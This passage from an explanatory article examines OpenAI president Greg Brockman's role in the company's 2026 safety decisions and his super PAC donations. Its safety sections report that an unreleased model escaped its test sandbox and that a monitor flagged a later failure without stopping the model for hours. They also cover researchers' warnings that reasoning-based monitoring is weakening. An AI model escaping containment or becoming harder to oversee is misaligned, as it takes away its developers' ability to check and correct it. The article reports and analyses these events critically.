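The incident happened before OpenAI broke up the team, so the break-up cannot have caused it, as the most obvious accusation would have it. The team still existed when the company misjudged its models. OpenAI's leaders may have ignored the team's warnings, or the team may have made the same mistake as everyone else. The leaders may also have reorganised the work because of the incident. No public evidence shows which of these is right, or whether Brockman had any part in the decision to break up the team.

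The better complaint is about what came afterwards, when OpenAI spread the team's work across the company instead of replacing the team, as it had with Leike's team in 2024. The Next Web asked who now does the estimating and whether that person can stop a launch, and OpenAI had not said. Spreading the work can be sensible, because safety specialists inside product teams may catch more problems, but it can also leave nobody with both the job and the standing to object.

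### Why had OpenAI not tested its sandbox?

Thompson pressed Brockman on the incident in September. OpenAI had talked in February about a programme to give trusted defenders access to its cyber-capable models, because it saw the capability coming. Thompson asked why it had not used those models on its own sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it ran its tests. To him, the company did not seem to have been particularly concerned about security.

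Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox, and that the AI did "very creative things" to get out of it. He added that early in 2026 OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to design a new sandbox from scratch, as secure as they could make it on cloud infrastructure, and that they had built it. This shows foresight, but it raises the question of why these models were running in a weaker sandbox. He did not say when the new one was ready or which tests used it.

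He also argued that starting a few months earlier would have achieved much less, because the models of the time were much worse at finding flaws. That is plausible for the huge job of fixing old software across a company. It is less convincing for the sandbox, since a model that could break out could presumably have found the weakness if asked.

After the incident, OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra, its newest model, to find and fix vulnerabilities. Brockman called the shift both cultural and operational. Reassigning a quarter of those engineers is a large sacrifice for a company racing to ship products, but the figure does not show how secure the systems now are.

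OpenAI slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026, though Brockman did not tell Thompson of any delayed launches that year. In August the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It was also slowing the release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026). It launched Astra in September, with Brockman as the face of the announcement. Around the start of October it shelved the launch of a later version that had failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

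OpenAI shelved a finished model, which Altman and Brockman had said in 2024 they would accept. This is the best evidence against the claim that the company always puts shipping first. But these were the company's decisions, and crediting Brockman with them would be as much of a guess as blaming him for the end of the Preparedness team.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

The same week, David Robinson, a safety employee who had resigned from OpenAI, rejected the whole approach. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an October essay for *The Atlantic* about why he had resigned, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

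Robinson argued that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures, and that these grow as the systems become more powerful. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, gives an example: OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face incident, but its defences soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand.

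This is a serious problem for Brockman's argument, which relies on OpenAI correcting faults once it has seen them. OpenAI had seen a very similar fault only weeks earlier, and it did not act quickly on the second failure even though that was visible too.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He also wanted researchers to develop the science needed to make models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

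The comparison is imperfect because airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes, which is a form of trial and error, and nuclear engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model. But regulators make manufacturers show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, which supports Robinson's main point that some of the proof should come before the risk.

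Brockman already accepts part of this for computer security. In his August post, he wrote that OpenAI was designing systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. Robinson wanted the whole company to adopt the same principle and have the patience to apply it. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and Constantin quoted him blaming a culture in which the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

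OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It has paused training, but it can keep a model's abilities within safe limits only if it knows what they are, and Brockman had conceded two months earlier that it had got this wrong. Robinson criticized OpenAI and the wider industry, and Reuters' report of his essay does not mention Brockman.

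### The dismissed researchers

Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit it. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

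Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outsiders only as their jobs required, under policies that OpenAI was still writing. Separately, Korbak said OpenAI had told him only verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and IT had failed to remove it when she asked; she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

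OpenAI stood by its decision, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

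Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the rules without knowing what the three shared and with whom. A company investigating a security breach has good reason to control information about it. But dismissing people who worked on the investigation without publicly explaining what they did could easily discourage others from speaking to auditors, even if the decision was justified. The letter does not name Brockman, and there is no public evidence that he ordered the dismissals.

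One part of the letter does conflict with something Brockman said. The researchers warned that OpenAI's most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. Developers can often catch a model planning something bad by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Korbak had been investigating why this had become less effective on models of Astra's class. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called such monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". A few weeks earlier, Brockman had called Astra "our most aligned model yet" and told Stratechery that OpenAI had "line of sight" on monitorability.

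Both could be true, since a model may behave better on average while becoming harder to check. But developers would then find it harder to know that it was behaving better. If they cannot see how a model reaches its decisions, they are more likely to miss the faults that iterative deployment is supposed to reveal. In public, Brockman was more optimistic about this than the people working on it.

Unlike the researchers' letter, a report by The Information named Brockman. According to its headline, he was pushing OpenAI toward cybersecurity and "a Showdown Over AI Safety". This ties him personally to a dispute over safety, in a year when he had come to run most of the company's business. The headline doesn't establish what he wanted or whether he was right, and a push into cybersecurity could make OpenAI's models safer as well as earn it money.

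## Does Brockman's political spending serve the mission or shield the industry from regulation?

Public records show much more about Brockman's political donations than about his part in OpenAI's safety decisions. He and his wife Anna personally donated the money, and the groups that received it had to report it to the US Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Both groups are super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. MAGA Inc. supports President Donald Trump, and Leading the Future campaigns on AI. Before September 2025, Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

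### How much the Brockmans gave

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing with the FEC, lists $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman, both dated 12 September 2025. Together they gave half of the $50.1 million in contributions the group received that year. Almost all the rest came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

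According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would pay their $50 million pledge in two halves, in 2025 and 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second payment would come by the end of March, but the couple never made it. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that by 31 March the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had doubled their contributions, while the Brockmans had added nothing. Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*, still listed the couple's total as $25 million in December 2026.

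Press accounts disagree about how much Greg and Anna Brockman gave to MAGA Inc. *OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home of a famous bald eagle* (Lake, 2026) reports that they gave $25 million each and credits the figure to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. But the Brennan Center wrote that they gave $25 million "together", and The Independent, citing an NBC News analysis of FEC records, reported $12.5 million from each of them on the same day in September 2025. Lake seems to have misread the source.

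MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), so the couple, its biggest donors in those six months, supplied about a quarter of it. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) called Brockman its top donor for all of 2025, but the Brennan Center puts the parent company of Crypto.com first, with $30 million.

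The couple's documented total for the two super PACs is therefore $50 million. Lake quoted an estimate of roughly $75 million to "Trump-aligned" groups, which matches the total if you add the unpaid half of the pledge.

### What Leading the Future wants

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly Democrats and Republicans in national and state races and to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The main committee passes money to two affiliates, Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

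The network denies that it wants to prevent all regulation. It says it supports federal rules and opposes policies it believes would stifle innovation (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Citation Needed describes the network's main goal as a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws.

There is a respectable case for replacing state AI laws with a single federal one. Companies release the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small firms. A good federal law would also protect people in states that would never pass their own. Someone who sincerely believed that AGI will benefit everyone could reasonably worry that badly drafted state laws would delay it.

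But the federal law does not exist. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that the industry's push for tech-friendly legislation was foundering in a deadlocked Congress. While the deadlock lasts, blocking a state law leaves companies with fewer rules and no federal replacements, which is why critics see the network as a shield. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) more neutrally described an industry spending more than ever to "fend off a growing patchwork of state rules".

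The label "anti-regulation corporate super PAC", which an opinion article in Common Dreams gave Leading the Future, is too simple. In May 2026 Build American AI said it supported an Illinois bill that would put guardrails on AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reported that the group nonetheless criticised the bill's requirement that outside auditors examine the most advanced models. The group said audits would be important if done properly, but that bureaucracies without enough AI expertise could make them political or ineffective.

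That may be a fair worry about how a government would run audits, but it is also an objection to the part of the bill that would do most to stop companies from assessing themselves. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, including its mandatory audits, according to Politico, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, said he was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI has since moved further from the network its president helped fund. In September its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and said the company would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called this choosing "meaningful action over policy perfection". If OpenAI is right about what the public needs until Congress acts, Brockman's $25 million went to a group that has been working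 against it.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-authored the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher in June.

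His supporters outspent the network by more than two to one, which weakens the case that the AI industry bought his defeat. But the race was so close that almost anything could have made the difference, including the attack ads. The spending gap doesn't prove that the network wasted its money either, because a dollar spent attacking a candidate may have more effect than a dollar spent praising one. There is no way to know for certain whether he would have won without the ads.

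The attack also gave Bores's cause more attention. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Other state legislators may now hesitate to write a similar bill, but they may also have noticed that Bores attracted $19 million in support.

The race is better evidence of the network's priorities than of its influence. According to Citation Needed, the network spent $8.2 million opposing candidates over the whole election cycle, essentially all of it against Bores. Bores co-wrote a law that applies only to the largest developers, so concern for small start-ups is unlikely to explain why the network targeted him. The spending could reflect a sincere objection to state-by-state rules or a wish to protect companies like OpenAI from this law.

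Brockman paid for much of this but may not have chosen the target. By the end of the cycle, the couple had supplied about 30% of the money the network's super PACs had raised. According to Stan, Brockman told the Wall Street Journal in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may or may not have been referring to Bores. But the network had announced from the start that it would campaign against unfriendly politicians, so he can't have been surprised that it did.

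### The November elections

Leading the Future was much less active in the general election. By 26 October, its network had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash on hand, according to an Intercept analysis cited by Bot Mutiny. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to general election races that were in doubt.

Citation Needed puts the network's spending for the whole cycle at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the rest opposed Bores. The biggest beneficiary was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, with $5.2 million.

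Citation Needed's tracker doesn't count wins and losses, and such a count would be a poor measure of the network's power. A group that mostly backs likely winners will have an impressive record even if it changes no results. It may still gain influence, since members of Congress with safe seats can also be grateful for help, but that would show up later in how they vote on AI bills.

The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept, and nothing in the report suggests Brockman arranged it. If the allegation is true, the arrangement would have made it harder for voters to see where a network he helped fund was sending its money.

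### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees were among those most bothered by the donations. Some saw them as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to the Wall Street Journal. At a staff meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Lehane about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. The Journal had reported that he took part in early conversations about founding the group.

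On 1 June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the network. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, a Semafor account based on internal Slack messages, that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had given employees a preview. Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," and said it had become a distraction for them. He said he and Anna had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

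This was a real but narrow concession. Brockman made it to colleagues, and the public learned of it from the New York Times at the end of September. He regretted what the super PAC was doing to OpenAI but did not say the PAC's aims were wrong, and "at this time" leaves him free to start giving again.

According to Semafor's headline, the employees forced him to back down, and the timing of his message supports this. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. But the second payment was already overdue at the end of March, weeks before the May meeting. Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons, or employees may have been complaining to him privately for longer than the public record shows.

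By July, seven employees had gone beyond complaining and given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules for the leading AI companies. Fearn, drawing on reporting by WIRED, writes that the founders created the group partly to counter the network Brockman backs.

Most of that money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society and who contributed $200,000. He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, and his disclosed political giving came to at least $428,000. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. Three alignment and safety researchers gave $5,000 each.

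Seven donors can't speak for all of OpenAI's staff, and their donations were tiny compared with Brockman's. By the end of June, the Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future's main committee. The donations are still unusual because the seven donors do safety work at OpenAI, as do many of those who have complained about its product releases, and they gave money to oppose a political project of the company's president.

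Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, concluded from this that the people with the best view of current risks were worried that "we aren't on track to get this right". She also suggested that the donations reflected well on OpenAI, because employees evidently felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". That is a fair point, and more persuasive coming from a critic. Many companies would have made life difficult for a researcher who funded their president's political opponents under his own name. Tolerating dissent is to OpenAI's credit as an employer, but it does not make the spending that provoked the dissent any wiser.

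### Why Brockman says he gave

Brockman told WIRED in early 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. He presented himself as an apolitical founder. He said AI would be "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" and that making it benefit everyone mattered most. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* quoted the interview with open hostility but reported his reasons.

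Brockman was right about public opinion. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Whether this justifies the donations depends on why people are worried. If they have misunderstood the technology, helping politicians resist a backlash could bring medicines and other benefits sooner. If they have understood it well enough, he is spending large sums to make their representatives less responsive to them. His confidence that he knows better fits poorly with OpenAI's own June statement that the public and governments, among others, should shape the future of AI, "not any one company or organization".

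This reasoning applies better to Leading the Future than to MAGA Inc. A donor to Leading the Future is paying for a campaign about AI, whereas MAGA Inc. supports everything Trump does, and Trump cannot run for president again. Gizmodo objected mainly to the administration's immigration crackdown. Brockman declined to comment on the crackdown directly and said instead that AI was "a uniting technology". Readers may dislike that answer, but it doesn't reveal anything about his approach to AI safety.

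The administration's AI policy is more relevant. It has promised looser rules and wants to regulate AI at the federal level instead of leaving it to the states. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* pointed out that OpenAI stands to benefit. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. An earlier draft allowed access up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30.

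According to Politico, David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had taken the industry's concerns to the president the night before Trump was due to sign the earlier version. The Decoder suggested that big donors may hope for this kind of influence, but nobody has connected the change to Brockman's money. Trump had favoured light regulation before the couple gave anything, so they may have been rewarding a policy Brockman already liked.

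### Were the donations personal?

OpenAI responds that the Brockmans spent their own money. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), it said that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

The evidence supports the company's account of where the money came from. The FEC filing names the Brockmans, and no other OpenAI executives joined them. Altman's largest contribution in 2025 was $7,000, according to Gizmodo, though he had earlier given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The disagreement over audits in Illinois also suggests that the network does not take instructions from OpenAI.

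Kate Rouch, OpenAI's head of marketing, made it harder to separate the company from the donations. When OpenAI hired Ann O'Leary, a former adviser to Hillary Clinton, the MAGA activist Katie Miller called the company "Woke AI" and asked why its senior leaders seemed to be anti-Trump. Rouch replied on X that it was "not true that all OAI execs are anti-Trump liberals", saying that she was a Republican and that the Brockmans had recently given $25 million to MAGA. The Decoder reported the exchange in *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations*.

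OpenAI says Brockman's donation had nothing to do with the company. Its head of marketing did not strictly contradict this when she cited the donation as evidence of his politics. A personal donation is such evidence, and OpenAI may not have approved her post. But she was using the donation to defend OpenAI's reputation with the president's allies, and Miller's husband is one of Trump's top advisers.

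Lehane's reported part in the early talks about Leading the Future raises a similar problem. OpenAI said in June that it does not direct the network, which can be true even if one of its senior executives helped to start it. In the same statement, OpenAI defended employees' freedom to advise political organisations in their own time but did not mention Lehane. Because his job is to shape AI policy for OpenAI, outsiders can't easily tell which conversations about AI policy he has in a personal capacity.

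Some customers have not accepted the distinction either. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that objects to Brockman's donations, said in June 2026 that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. The figure comes from the campaign itself, and many people who pledge to cancel a service never do, so it is weak evidence of lost business.

Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that argues for more disclosure of corporate political spending. He told Fearn that boards should consider the damage executives' personal donations can do when they overlap with a company's regulatory interests. Brockman's donations overlap almost completely with OpenAI's interests. He runs most of the company's business, and strict rules could reduce the value of his stake. Calling the donations personal doesn't remove this conflict of interest, though the conflict doesn't prove that he gave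 to protect his stake.
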